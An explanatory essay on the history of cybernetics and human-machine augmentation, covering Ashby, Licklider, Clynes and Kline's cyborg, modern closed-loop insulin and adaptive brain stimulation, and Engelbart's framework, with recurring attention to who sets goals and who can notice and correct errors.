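# Cyborgs and augmented intellect: how people and machines are joined, and who stays in control

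## Background: feedback, computers as partners, and the question of control

In 1960, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline defined a cyborg as an organism with added components that extend its self-regulation without conscious attention. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as raising a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems by improving the whole system in which the person works. Both ideas join people to machines, but a cyborg's components handle a task so that it doesn't have to think about it, while augmentation leaves the task with the person and aims to make him or her better at it. Present-day combinations range from electrodes in the brain to AI programs that operate a computer for their user, and in all of them it matters who is in control.

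### Feedback, set points and homeostasis

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target value, called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. A room thermostat set to 20°C, for example, measures the air temperature, switches the heating on when the reading falls below 20°C and switches it off once the room is warm again. The thermostat needs no information about why the room cooled, so it responds the same way to an open window and a frosty night.

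The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C in a similar way. Nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, respond to the temperature of the blood and to signals from the skin. If the body is too cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver. If it is too warm, the vessels widen and the skin sweats. An infection can raise the set point, causing a fever, which is why a patient can shiver while already hot. This automatic maintenance of stable internal conditions, including blood pressure, is called homeostasis.

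Cybernetics was the study of such loops in machines, animals and societies, using a single set of concepts. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of its pioneers, described it as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine", or more briefly as the art of steersmanship (Ashby, 1956).

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained survival to biologists as a problem of regulation. An animal stays alive as long as certain "essential variables", such as its temperature or blood volume, stay within limits. Outside disturbances can push them past those limits. A regulator is anything that stands between a disturbance and the essential variables and weakens the disturbance's effect, such as a tortoise's shell, a fencer's skill in parrying or an automatic pilot.

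One can therefore judge a regulator by how little disturbance it lets through. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two heated water baths for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives the buyer no information about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Likewise, passengers with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the weather outside is gusty. This suits the passengers, but it is awkward for someone responsible for the flight, because a smooth ride also removes the cues that the automatic pilot is close to the limit of what it can correct. However, only the essential variables need shielding. A fencer watches every movement of his opponent while his blood volume stays normal, and an instrument panel can show a crew the gusts that nobody on board feels.

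### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

A person who wants something regulated can do it themselves or build a machine to do it. Ashby measured both options in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Suppose that a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling. That makes 36,500 bits of selection a year. If the owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the owner's selection is amplified about 36 times. Most of the difference comes from the surroundings, which supply the temperature at each moment to the thermostat and not to the owner. This is why the owner has fewer choices to make, and also why the owner doesn't know the details of the corrections.

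In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) applied this reasoning to problem solving. His premise was that finding an answer means selecting it from a set of possibilities, and that the possibilities are very easy to generate. A child who scribbles at random will eventually write a correct trigonometric equation, and would become a mathematician by no longer writing the incorrect ones. If the equation has thirteen symbols, each drawn from fifty signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, so 73 yes-or-no choices pick out the right one.

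The amount of selection a person does depends on the set they choose from as well as on what they choose. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one makes a one-bit selection. His secretary, who finds the same plumber's number in a directory of 50,000, makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer could, even though it selects only what the designer made it select. He compared the designer to a stoker. Medieval engineers knew that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in, yet one man shovelling coal can keep every wheel in a factory turning, because his small effort releases a second, larger supply of energy. Similarly, a gardener only has to select a sieve, which then selects the stones for him.

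The proposed machine couples two systems, one of which contains the problem. The designer builds the other to keep sending random changes to the first until a stated condition holds there, and to come to rest only then. Ashby had a small working example, the Homeostat, made of four interacting boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine tried new internal settings from about 300,000 random combinations until they were. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would stabilize the needles.

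Time is the serious difficulty. Ashby estimated that examining every possibility for the next two moves by each side in a chess position would take nearly a billion billion years at a million a second. He argued that this is an upper bound, because a solver can search in a fast model instead of the real thing, use existing knowledge to rule out many possibilities at once, and sometimes settle parts of the answer one at a time. Trying every combination of a thousand components with a hundred options each would be hopeless. If the components are independent, 100,000 trials are enough, which takes little more than a day at one a second. One has to find out case by case whether a problem can be divided this way, and Ashby claimed only that the method remained possible.

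In this scheme, the person names the goal. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would find an organisation that is stable under those conditions. Checking such an answer can be far easier than finding it, since anyone can count the unemployed. But the conditions don't constrain anything they leave out, so a person could get exactly what they specified and still reject it. Ashby's first sketch coupled the solver to the real economy, so the rejected attempts would have happened to real people. Searching in a model avoids that but requires trusting the model.

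TIME's *Science* pages compared the amplifier to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the muscle power of the man at the controls. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because a bulldozer driver can see where the blade is going. Engelbart adopted the term in 1962 for his own, rather different, programme.

### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for a partnership in which person and computer work on a problem together from the start. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association. A fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, for example, cannot reproduce without each other. He thought no such partnership between people and computers yet existed. Older machines were extensions of an arm or an eye, and the human operator supplied all the initiative. In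 some large computer systems the roles were reversed, and operators mainly did what the designers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis either.

In 1960, computers could help only with problems that someone had already fully formulated. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over before the commander gets the results, which are twenty feet of printed numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

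Licklider based his case for closer coupling partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of the speech-to-noise ratio. He spent several hours putting the data into comparable form, then a few seconds reading off the answer. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice how heavily his choice of what to work on depended on whether the clerical labour was feasible.

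This is thin evidence, as Licklider acknowledged. He was his own only subject, and keeping the record soon became his main activity. If the figure is accepted anyway, a machine that removed all the preparation would cut the time for the same work to 15 per cent. The benefit could be larger if people then attempted problems they now avoid, or smaller because not all of the preparation was clerical. Somebody had to notice that the six measures differed and decide how to convert them, and a person who receives only the finished graph may never learn that there was a decision to make.

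In the partnership Licklider expected, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and do the routine work between decisions. People would also handle very improbable situations when they arose. He considered this one of the operator's most important functions, because the combined probability of many unlikely situations can be too large to neglect.

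Licklider also expected people to instruct computers differently. Programmers specified each step to a computer, whereas people usually give one another a goal and a way to tell when they have reached it. A traveller going from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, rarely has every turn written down. Licklider wanted computers to accept goals in this way, which would shift some of the choice of method from the person to the machine.

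Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be ten or 500. In the best-known early argument for partnership with computers, he therefore presented it as an interim stage and did not explain who would set the goals afterwards.

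### Present-day terms and three questions

A brain-computer interface is a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands, stimulates the brain, or does both. The recording electrodes may sit on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it. A program called a decoder uses the signals to estimate what the user intends, such as where a cursor should go.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can write, answer questions and produce computer code by predicting one small piece after another, but its output can be wrong even when it is fluent.

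An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own, such as operating a computer. Many agents are language models with access to other programs. The result of each action becomes part of the model's input for producing the next one. The user typically states the goal in ordinary words, much as Licklider hoped.

People and machines can be joined in at least three ways. A device may regulate the body unnoticed, as a cardiac pacemaker does when it stimulates a heart that beats too slowly. A person may operate a tool, such as a spreadsheet, and direct each step. Or a system may act on the person's behalf, as when an AI agent books a flight and its user sees only the confirmation. The same device can fit more than one of these descriptions. A brain-computer interface that moves a cursor exactly as its user intends is a tool, but it also acts on the user's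 behalf when its software guesses the destination and steers towards it.

We can tell such cases apart by asking who sets the goal, who acts, and who can notice and correct an error. These need not be the same person. A doctor chooses the pacemaker's settings, the device delivers the pulses, and the patient may not feel what either does. With the spreadsheet, one person does nearly everything but can still miss a mistake in a formula. The traveller sets the goal and lets the agent act, and may discover a wrong date only after the agent has paid.

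Errors also come in two kinds. A thermostat may fail to hold 20°C, or it may hold 20°C in a room that ought to be at 15. Comparing the temperature with the set point reveals only the first fault. To find the second, someone has to ask whether the set point is right, even when the loop is working well. Oversight is a person's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it, and it has to cover both kinds of error. It requires information about the system, enough understanding to judge that information, and a way to intervene while intervention still helps. A patient with a switch but no readings lacks the information, and a traveller who reads the confirmation after a non-refundable purchase lacks a way to intervene in time.

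## Clynes and Kline's cyborg: regulating the body without conscious effort

In space, a human body has no air, almost no outside pressure and little protection from radiation. The usual remedy is to bring a piece of the Earth's environment in a cabin or spacesuit. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed changing the traveller's body instead.

Clynes and Kline compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish crossing land in a small quantity of water, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts". They imagined a fish trained in biochemistry and engineering, with a good laboratory, that would build a device for breathing air so it could live on land. Animals already handle temperature in different ways, each suited to where it evolved. Humans hold their temperature nearly constant, hibernating animals let it fall for months, and many fish take on the temperature of the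 water. Clynes and Kline thought that drugs and electronic devices could now produce comparable changes within one person's lifetime, without altering heredity.

Both men worked at Rockland State Hospital in Orangeburg, New York, where, according to A Future Worth Thinking About, they met by chance in 1956. Clynes designed physiological instruments and ran the hospital's Dynamic Simulation Lab. Kline was a psychiatrist who had helped introduce the tranquillizer reserpine and the "psychic energizers", an early class of antidepressants. They first presented the idea at an Air Force symposium in May 1960, under the title "Drugs, Space and Cybernetics". The title fits, because more of their proposals rely on drugs than on machinery.

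### The definition

Clynes and Kline gave the name "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, to an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenous" means coming from outside the body. They intended the extension to fit the organism for new environments.

There are two reasons to require that the device work without the person's attention. First, the nerves and glands that control heart rate, temperature and digestion adjust without a conscious decision, so a device that waited for one would be out of step with them. Second, an astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting things merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". If ten bodily quantities each needed a check every ten minutes, the astronaut would have to make one check a minute, day and night, while also flying the vehicle. Clynes and Kline wanted such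 "robot-like problems" handled automatically, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

This is a good argument for handing over frequent, routine corrections. It is weaker for rare decisions, which take little time and may be the ones where judgement matters. A device can also work unnoticed while keeping a record for the traveller to consult, but Clynes and Kline did not describe a way to display one. The conflict between working unnoticed and being checked also arises with devices that are not implanted.

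### The osmotic pump

The one working device they described was a capsule developed by S. Rose that injects a drug slowly and continuously. It relies on osmosis, the movement of water through a membrane towards the saltier side. Water seeps into a compartment of concentrated salt, and the compartment swells and pushes the drug out through a small opening. The capsule therefore needs no motor or battery.

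Clynes and Kline reported that existing capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. Five years earlier, researchers had implanted an injector 7 cm long under the skin of rats weighing 150–250 g. The injector weighed 15 g, or 6 to 10 per cent of each rat's weight. Clynes and Kline reported no general harm to the rats' health, but they did not say how many rats were used or how their health was assessed. Doctors had also used the apparatus to give people continuous injections of heparin, which prevents blood clots.

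A photograph in the article shows a 220 g rat with a pump under its skin, and the caption calls the rat "one of the first Cyborgs". The animal came to represent the idea. *The Human Parameter in Space Flight*, Sharpe's 1963 review for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, included a picture of a "Cyborg Mouse" with the Rose pump, shortly before one of artificial hearts.

The rat, however, only partly meets the article's own definition of a cyborg. The pump needed no attention from the animal, but it measured nothing, so it kept delivering the drug in the same way even if the rat's condition changed. The experimenters chose the drug and the dose, and only they could notice if either was wrong. To extend the rat's self-regulation, the pump would have needed a sensor and a way to adjust the dose to the readings.

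### A loop for blood pressure

Clynes and Kline described such a system for systolic blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts. The pump releases a drug in an amount that depends on the difference between the measured pressure and the set point, which they called the reference value. The drug can be a vasodilator, which lowers the pressure by widening the blood vessels, or an adrenergic drug, which acts like adrenaline and can raise it. They thought such a system "would be possible today" if someone determined what pressure it should maintain and chose suitable drugs.

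They gave no figures, so the following ones are invented. The reference value is 120 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure). A disturbance would raise the pressure by 20 mm Hg if nothing opposed it. The loop has a gain of 4, meaning that it lowers the pressure by 4 mm Hg for every 1 mm Hg of error that remains. If *e* is the remaining error, then

*e* = 20 − 4*e*, so *e* = 20/(1 + 4) = 4 mm Hg.

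The pressure settles at 124 mm Hg instead of 140. A gain of 9 would leave an error of 2 mm Hg, and a gain of 19 would leave 1. This kind of loop never removes the error completely, because without any error it would release no drug. Engineers solve this by having the controller add up the error over time, so that a small, persistent error keeps increasing the dose.

A high gain can make the pressure unstable when the drug acts slowly. Suppose that each dose takes full effect only by the next reading. The controller responds to the first error of 20 mm Hg with a reduction of 80, which takes the pressure to 60 mm Hg below the reference value. The next correction overshoots even further in the other direction. If the controller instead moves the dose only a tenth of the way towards the calculated amount after each reading, the errors are 20, 12, 8, 6, 5 and so on, approaching 4. These smaller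 adjustments keep the pressure stable but correct it more slowly.

The choice of drug also limits what a pump can correct. A pump that holds only a vasodilator can lower blood pressure but not raise it. If the pressure falls too far, the pump can only stop while the body clears the drug.

### Who chooses the reference value

Clynes and Kline acknowledged that their loop required knowing the best blood pressure under various space conditions. Nobody knew this in 1960, since no human had yet been in space. The scientists who designed the system would have had to pick a value, and the loop would have held the traveller's blood pressure at it.

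If the designers choose the wrong reference value, a stronger feedback loop holds the body further from the healthy one. Suppose that in weightlessness a traveller's blood pressure would naturally settle at 105 mm Hg, which is also the healthiest value, but the designers have set the reference to 120. The device holds the pressure at 117 with a gain of 4 and at 119 with a gain of 14. Someone who judged the device by how close it kept the pressure to the reference would prefer the higher gain.

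The loop can also hide an injury, much as Ashby's automatic pilot hides rough weather from the passengers. If the traveller is bleeding internally, the device responds to the falling blood pressure with a drug that raises it. The pressure may look nearly normal for a while, but the steadily rising dose is evidence that something is wrong.

A different approach is to change the body's own target values. For the heart and circulation, Clynes and Kline suggested altering these "homeostatic references" or electrically stimulating selected brain centres. This would leave fewer devices to maintain, but travellers might no longer feel a warning, since a person whose target temperature has been lowered does not shiver on cooling to it.

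### Available techniques and projections

Clynes and Kline discussed about twenty problems of space travel. They wrote that existing knowledge would probably suffice for some of their solutions, while others were projections that "must resemble science fiction". They did not label each solution, but their wording usually shows which kind it is.

| Problem | Proposal | Status in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
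| Sleep | Keep the crew awake with psychic energizers, with a few hours of sleep a day at most | "A present-day reality", according to the article |
| Heart and circulation | Deliver existing drugs through Rose injectors | Drugs and pump available, target values unknown |
| Radiation | Let a sensor trigger injections of protective drugs | Drugs tested on monkeys, combined system only proposed |
| Food, water and oxygen | Cool the traveller or induce hibernation | Several possible methods, none established |
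| Muscle wasting | Find drugs that maintain muscle tone | Further research needed into the causes |
| Breathing | Replace the lungs' work with a solar or nuclear device that recovers oxygen from carbon dioxide | Projection |
| Urine | Remove the poisons and return the fluid to the veins | Projection |

The claim about sleep looks the most practical, but it has held up poorly. Clynes and Kline wrote that tests showed efficiency tended to increase with psychic energizers, but they did not identify the tests. They also considered prolonged use entirely feasible. Iproniazid, the best known of these drugs, left the American market in 1961 because it could damage the liver.

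Cooling the body was central to the plan. Clynes and Kline estimated that an astronaut uses 10 lb of supplies a day (2 lb of oxygen, 4 lb of fluid and 4 lb of food), or 3,650 lb a year. A colder body would need less. Cooling was also supposed to make pressure suits unnecessary. Body fluids boil at body temperature when the pressure is low enough, and cooling them lowers the pressure at which they boil. But the gain is limited, because even at 20°C, far below what a conscious person can tolerate, water boils at about 18 mm Hg. The pressure in space is practically zero, so the skin and tissues would have to supply the remaining pressure.

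Hibernation is also hard to reconcile with the aim of freeing the traveller to explore. For flights of a year or longer, Clynes and Kline saw "little or no reason" for an astronaut to be awake for long periods unless an emergency arose. They did not say who or what would recognize the emergency and wake him. They also foresaw that travellers who stayed awake could have too little to do. Volunteers in isolation experiments had reported a "desire for action", and actions without a visible purpose were highly disturbing. Clynes and Kline therefore wanted to arrange the traveller's situation so that his actions had a perceptible result.

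### Medication that the traveller could not refuse

Clynes and Kline thought nobody could yet design a complete automatic system for certain conditions, including psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. A system that regulates blood pressure can measure the pressure and adjust it toward a target, but they had no comparable measurement or target for psychosis.

Clynes and Kline suggested filling an emergency osmotic pump with reserpine and a phenothiazine, one of the antipsychotic drugs of the time. But people in a psychotic episode often deny that anything is wrong with them, so the space traveller might refuse the medication. They wrote that, if monitoring was adequate, there should be provision for "triggering administration of the medication remotely from earth or by a companion".

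So the original proposal already included a way to override the person inside the cyborg. This makes sense because a delusional pilot could kill the whole crew, and the illness itself may prevent him from recognizing that he needs treatment. But the ground crew could also mistake a valid warning for a delusion. Suppose an astronaut insists that the air supply is contaminated while the instruments on the ground show nothing unusual. If the ground crew treats his insistence as a symptom, his objections to the drug will seem to confirm that he is ill. After the injection, he may also be less able to collect the evidence that would prove him right.

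A companion on board could inspect the air supply directly, but people on Earth would have to rely on delayed data from the spacecraft. *A Cyborg Space Race* (Mullen, 2010) gives the radio delay to Mars as 3 to 30 minutes each way, so a command sent as soon as the data arrived would reach the spacecraft 6 to 60 minutes after the events that prompted it. Clynes and Kline did not discuss such delays, or whether the traveller would have agreed to the arrangement before launch.

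Clynes and Kline also gave the traveller a similar power over himself. If he was in extreme pain after an accident, he should be able to "elect a state of unconsciousness", using drugs or an electronic device. They were also interested in hypnosis, and were working on a preparation to make people easier to hypnotize. They listed "abdication of executive control" as one of the things still to learn about hypnosis. Their proposals could therefore let other people make some of the traveller's decisions, as well as letting a device do his body's routine work.

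### The NASA study

NASA commissioned a study of the idea, whose final report was *Engineering Man for Space* (1963). According to Mullen, the study considered organ replacement, drugs, hibernation and even "master control" over an astronaut's brain and body. It concluded that replacing the heart, lungs and kidneys, the organs that space travel strains most, was not feasible with the technology of the time.

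The artificial kidney shows how large the gap was. In the 1960s it was the size of a refrigerator, partly because it had to filter so much fluid. By 2010 engineers had a prototype that a patient could wear as a very bulky belt, but they still had nothing to implant. These hardware limits did not settle whether a small loop regulating a single quantity, such as blood pressure, would work.

NASA lost interest, although accounts differ on how quickly. Vice describes nearly a decade of active support that had faded by the late 1960s. A *New York Times* column, reposted by Carder-Russell (1997) in *MEDIA*, reported that NASA published several reports but quickly dropped the word "cyborg" in favour of terms such as "teleoperator" and "human augmentation". These accounts can both be true, since NASA could have dropped the word and kept funding the research. NASA continued to enclose astronauts in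 an artificial environment, and by 2010 its research on their health concentrated on drugs, exercise, radiation shielding and better spacesuits. Mullen suggests this is partly because NASA wants its astronauts to come home, and a body altered for space might not do well on Earth.

### What happened to the word

In "Where are the Cyborgs in Cybernetics?" (2009), the historian Ronald Kline (not the psychiatrist Kline) found that cyborg research was a minor area of cybernetics in the field's early decades, despite the cyborg's name. Most cyberneticians compared people with machines and had little interest in fusing them. Ashby, for example, could use a thermostat to explain how an animal regulates itself without proposing to join the two.

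*The Cyborg*, a thesis on the idea's origins, argues that Clynes and Kline combined the science fiction of their day with their own expertise. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* lists the comic *Space Man* (1962) and Frank Herbert's novel *The Eyes of Heisenberg* (1966) among the word's early appearances in fiction. Journalists were also fascinated by how strange a cyborg would look. One, in a magazine article that appears in Orwell Today's *Cyborg Man*, described a traveller in a skintight suit, with partly collapsed lungs and cooled blood, and wondered whether he could still be called human.

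In 1985, the historian of science Donna Haraway gave the word a different meaning in "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", published in *Socialist Review*. Her cyborg was an image of the breakdown of boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the non-physical. She used it to argue for a feminist politics that did not depend on a fixed idea of what is natural. In *Cyborgs at Large* (Penley and Ross, 1990), an interview with Haraway, Ross called the essay a "cult text".

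A cyborg in Haraway's sense need not contain any device. *You Are Cyborg*, a 1997 magazine profile, introduces her as a cyborg and adds that, by her own account, she has the same internal organs as everyone else. Both statements can be true because her claim concerned how technology shapes people's lives and categories. We can't use that claim to determine whether a particular implant regulates anything, so an argument that switches between her sense of "cyborg" and Clynes and Kline's will be unsound.

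Counting cyborgs raises the same problem. The column that Carder-Russell reposted mentions an estimate that about 10 per cent of the population were already simple cyborgs, which included everyone with a pacemaker, a prosthesis or a similar part. Under the 1960 definition, a pacemaker that senses the heartbeat and fills in missing beats probably qualifies, but a plain artificial leg does not, because it doesn't regulate anything inside the body.

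In an interview for *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), Clynes went beyond the original definition and counted even a person riding a bicycle as a cyborg, because rider and machine work together so closely. The bicycle is not part of the body and does nothing to keep the body internally stable, although a practised rider does balance without thinking about it. Clynes also imagined four later cyborgs, numbered II to V. Cyborg II would train its emotions through mental exercises, Cyborgs III and IV would have altered genes, and Cyborg V's mind would separate from its body.

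His objection to later uses was therefore that they dehumanized the idea, not that they were too broad. In the same interview he complained that the *Terminator* films had made a monster of it. He held that a cyborg keeps its capacity for emotion and its essential nature. The 1997 column questioned this, asking how a person could remain fundamentally the same after changes to the senses and body through which they experience the world. That question clearly applies to Cyborg V, but hardly to the blood-pressure loop.

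### Automated insulin delivery

The clearest present-day counterpart to the blood-pressure loop is a system that treats type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump worn on the body adjusts the flow of insulin. The system can only lower glucose, just as a pump that holds only a vasodilator can only lower blood pressure. When glucose falls too low, the pump can stop, but it cannot remove the insulin it has already delivered, which is why prediction is so important.

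Brown and colleagues tested one such system, Control-IQ, in "Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes" (2019). They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a pump and a glucose sensor without this automation. The main measure was the share of time glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). It rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the automated system and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

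Participants knew which system they had, which may have affected how they managed their diabetes. However, a sensor recorded the outcome, and six months is long enough for much of the novelty to wear off. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump. Even when the controller calculates the right dose, a problem like this can keep the insulin from reaching the body, and a person then has to notice it.

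The system regulates glucose, but it still needs the user's conscious attention. Users have to tell it about meals, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to catch up with the glucose from a large one. They also replace sensors and tubing and respond to alarms. At night, when users are not eating, the system comes much closer to the regulation without conscious effort that Clynes and Kline had in mind.

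The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Control-IQ in 2019, and in February 2025 it cleared a newer version for adults with type 2 diabetes as well. Control-IQ users can enter their own insulin settings, select sleep and exercise modes that change the target range, or switch the automation off, but they cannot enter any target they want. A competing system, Omnipod 5, offers targets from 110 to 150 mg/dL. The manufacturer therefore decides which targets are available, and the patient and doctor choose among them.

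### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in brain areas that help to control movement. Conventional stimulators keep the pulses at a constant strength until someone changes it. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity through implanted electrodes and adjusts the strength in response. A common signal is the beta rhythm, activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. The device strengthens the pulses when the rhythm rises above a threshold and weakens them when the rhythm falls.

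Oehrn and colleagues compared the two methods in "Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease" (2024). Four men received both in random order, without being told which was in use. The researchers chose a signal for each patient, and gamma rhythms, which are faster than beta, worked best in these four. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time the patients spent with their most troublesome movement symptom. The blinding is a strength because expectations can strongly affect how people with Parkinson's disease feel and move. However, four patients are far too few to show how often the method would help others, and the comparison was with settings that doctors had already optimized for these men.

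In February 2025, the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease. It runs on the company's existing implants and uses activity in and around the beta range, so the results for gamma rhythms in four men do not directly apply to it.

The stimulator comes closer than the insulin system to meeting the condition about attention, because the patient doesn't have to report meals or anything else to it. But the insulin system measures glucose, the quantity it is meant to control, while the stimulator measures a brain rhythm that is only associated with good or bad movement. The rhythm may stay within its limits while the patient's hand shakes, and then the patient, rather than the device, detects the problem. Both devices also depart from the original purpose, since they make up for a lost function in an ordinary environment rather than adapt people to a new one.

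A clinician selects the signal, the thresholds and the upper and lower limits of stimulation. Patients can use a handheld controller to turn the stimulation off or switch between programs the clinician has made available. They can report that a setting feels wrong, but they usually have to visit the clinic to get a new threshold. Rules on access to implants affect who else may read or alter the threshold.

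## Engelbart's framework: people, language, tools, methods and training

A cyborg's devices take over work that needs no thought, but Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, was interested in work that needs a great deal of it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart (1962) wrote that augmentation could help people understand complex problems faster or better, or gain some useful understanding where they had none. It could also help them find solutions faster, find better ones, or solve problems they could not solve before. He had in mind problems that diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers face, whether for twenty minutes or twenty years. He thought the complexity of such problems was growing faster than the population or the economy.

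### Four means and one system

Engelbart began with what people can already do. Someone with ordinary senses, muscles and brain who grew up without cars, libraries or telephones cannot drive through traffic, request a book or call a committee meeting. Native ability is not what this person lacks. Other people acquire the missing part from their culture, and Engelbart divided these "augmentation means" into four classes:

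- Artifacts are physical objects that people use for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols attached to those concepts.
- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organizes work towards a goal.
- Training brings a person's skill with artifacts, language and methodology up to a usable level.

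Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of the report, asked what 427 × 784 is. Few people can work this out in their heads, but it is easy with pencil and paper. Besides the pencil, we use numerals, which belong to language and let us split the problem into 427 × 4 = 1,708, 427 × 80 = 34,160 and 427 × 700 = 298,900, which add up to 334,768. The rule for splitting it is methodology, and years of practice at school are training. Someone with a pencil but only Roman numerals, or without the multiplication tables, would make little progress.

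Engelbart studied people together with their language, tools, methods and training. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained". He argued that a change to a tool, a language or a method matters only through the processes in which somebody uses it. An inventor might improve the pencil, for example, when the numerals are what need improving.

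### The memo and the executive capability

People solve large problems in small steps, and each step consists of smaller ones. Writing a memo involves writing sentences, which involves forming letters, which involves making pencil strokes. Engelbart called this a hierarchy of processes and sorted them by where they take place. Explicit-human processes, such as deciding what to say, happen entirely inside the person. Explicit-artifact processes, such as the movement of a typewriter's linkage after someone presses a key, happen entirely in the tool. Composite processes, such as typing a word, combine the two.

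His main example is writing an important memo, which involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a paper copy and distributing it. If the memo is only a paragraph long, the writer can plan, develop and compose it mentally, and only producing the copy and distributing it are composite. For a complex memo, all five processes may be composite, because the writer needs notes, outlines and several drafts.

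Someone also has to decide when to do each of these things, an ability Engelbart called the executive capability. It includes planning, selecting and supervising, and it can come from learned methods and rules of thumb but also from habit, intuition or prejudice. A writer who is weak at this might write excellent paragraphs for a memo that no longer needs to be sent.

Executive work takes up time and talent. Engelbart compared the hierarchy to a network of contractors, each of whom plans, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them, with production workers at the bottom. If the workers somehow knew what to do and when, the contractors would be unnecessary. In the H-LAM/T system, one person does all these jobs in turn, usually without training for most of them. Suppose a writer has ten hours for a report and spends six organizing the work and four doing it. A tool that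 halves the organizing time leaves seven hours for the work itself, an increase of 75 per cent.

Engelbart had experienced the problem himself. For eight years he kept his notes on edge-notched cards that he could sort with a needle, usually with one thought on each card. When he tried to write a project memo this way, he divided the cards into groups for the memo's specification, organization and content, then found that each group split into smaller ones. Copying statements from card to card was tedious, and when he wanted to change one, he couldn't always remember why he had settled on it. Keeping track of the cards left him too little time and thought for the memo. This is only one man's experience with one filing system, but it is real, and he invented most of his other examples.

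### The writing machine

Engelbart showed how far the effects of a small improvement can spread by asking readers to imagine a fast electric typewriter that prints every character with a hidden code in its ink and shape. The writer runs a stylus along a line of old text, the stylus reads the code, and the machine types a copy, in effect copying and pasting on paper.

Copying text is a low-level capability, but it affects higher ones. The writer can assemble trial drafts from pieces of old ones, so a first draft can be a jumble of ideas to rearrange later. Because changes now take little effort, keeping files of reusable material also becomes practical, and these files let the writer attempt more complicated work. A new high-level capability can also affect lower ones, by giving a purpose to things that were possible all along. For example, anyone can number paragraphs, but few people bother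 until they need to find passages in a large file.

Timing the machine against an ordinary typewriter would therefore miss most of its value. However, errors can spread in the same way. If a writer puts a wrong figure into the file of reusable passages, it may appear in every later memo without anyone having to retype it and perhaps question it.

Engelbart also expected improvements to reinforce one another. Better ways of arranging symbols help a person form better concepts, and better concepts help that person devise more powerful ways of arranging symbols. He thought that most people who considered computer aids pictured only a single pass through this loop. He did not estimate how much each pass would add, which determines whether the total gain has a limit. If the first pass adds 10 percentage points and each later pass adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20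 points, but if every pass adds 10, the total grows without limit.

### Where the intelligence is

Engelbart looked for the source of intelligence by mentally taking apart a computer doing a complex job. A programmer can break the job down into statements in a programming language, then into smaller functions, then into the machine's basic commands. A machine designer can show which hardware units carry out the commands, and other engineers can trace those units down to transistors and resistors. No single part accounts for the sophisticated behaviour. Engelbart concluded that intelligence depends on organization. He borrowed the biologists' word "synergism", which means that things acting together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, and thought that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in this way.

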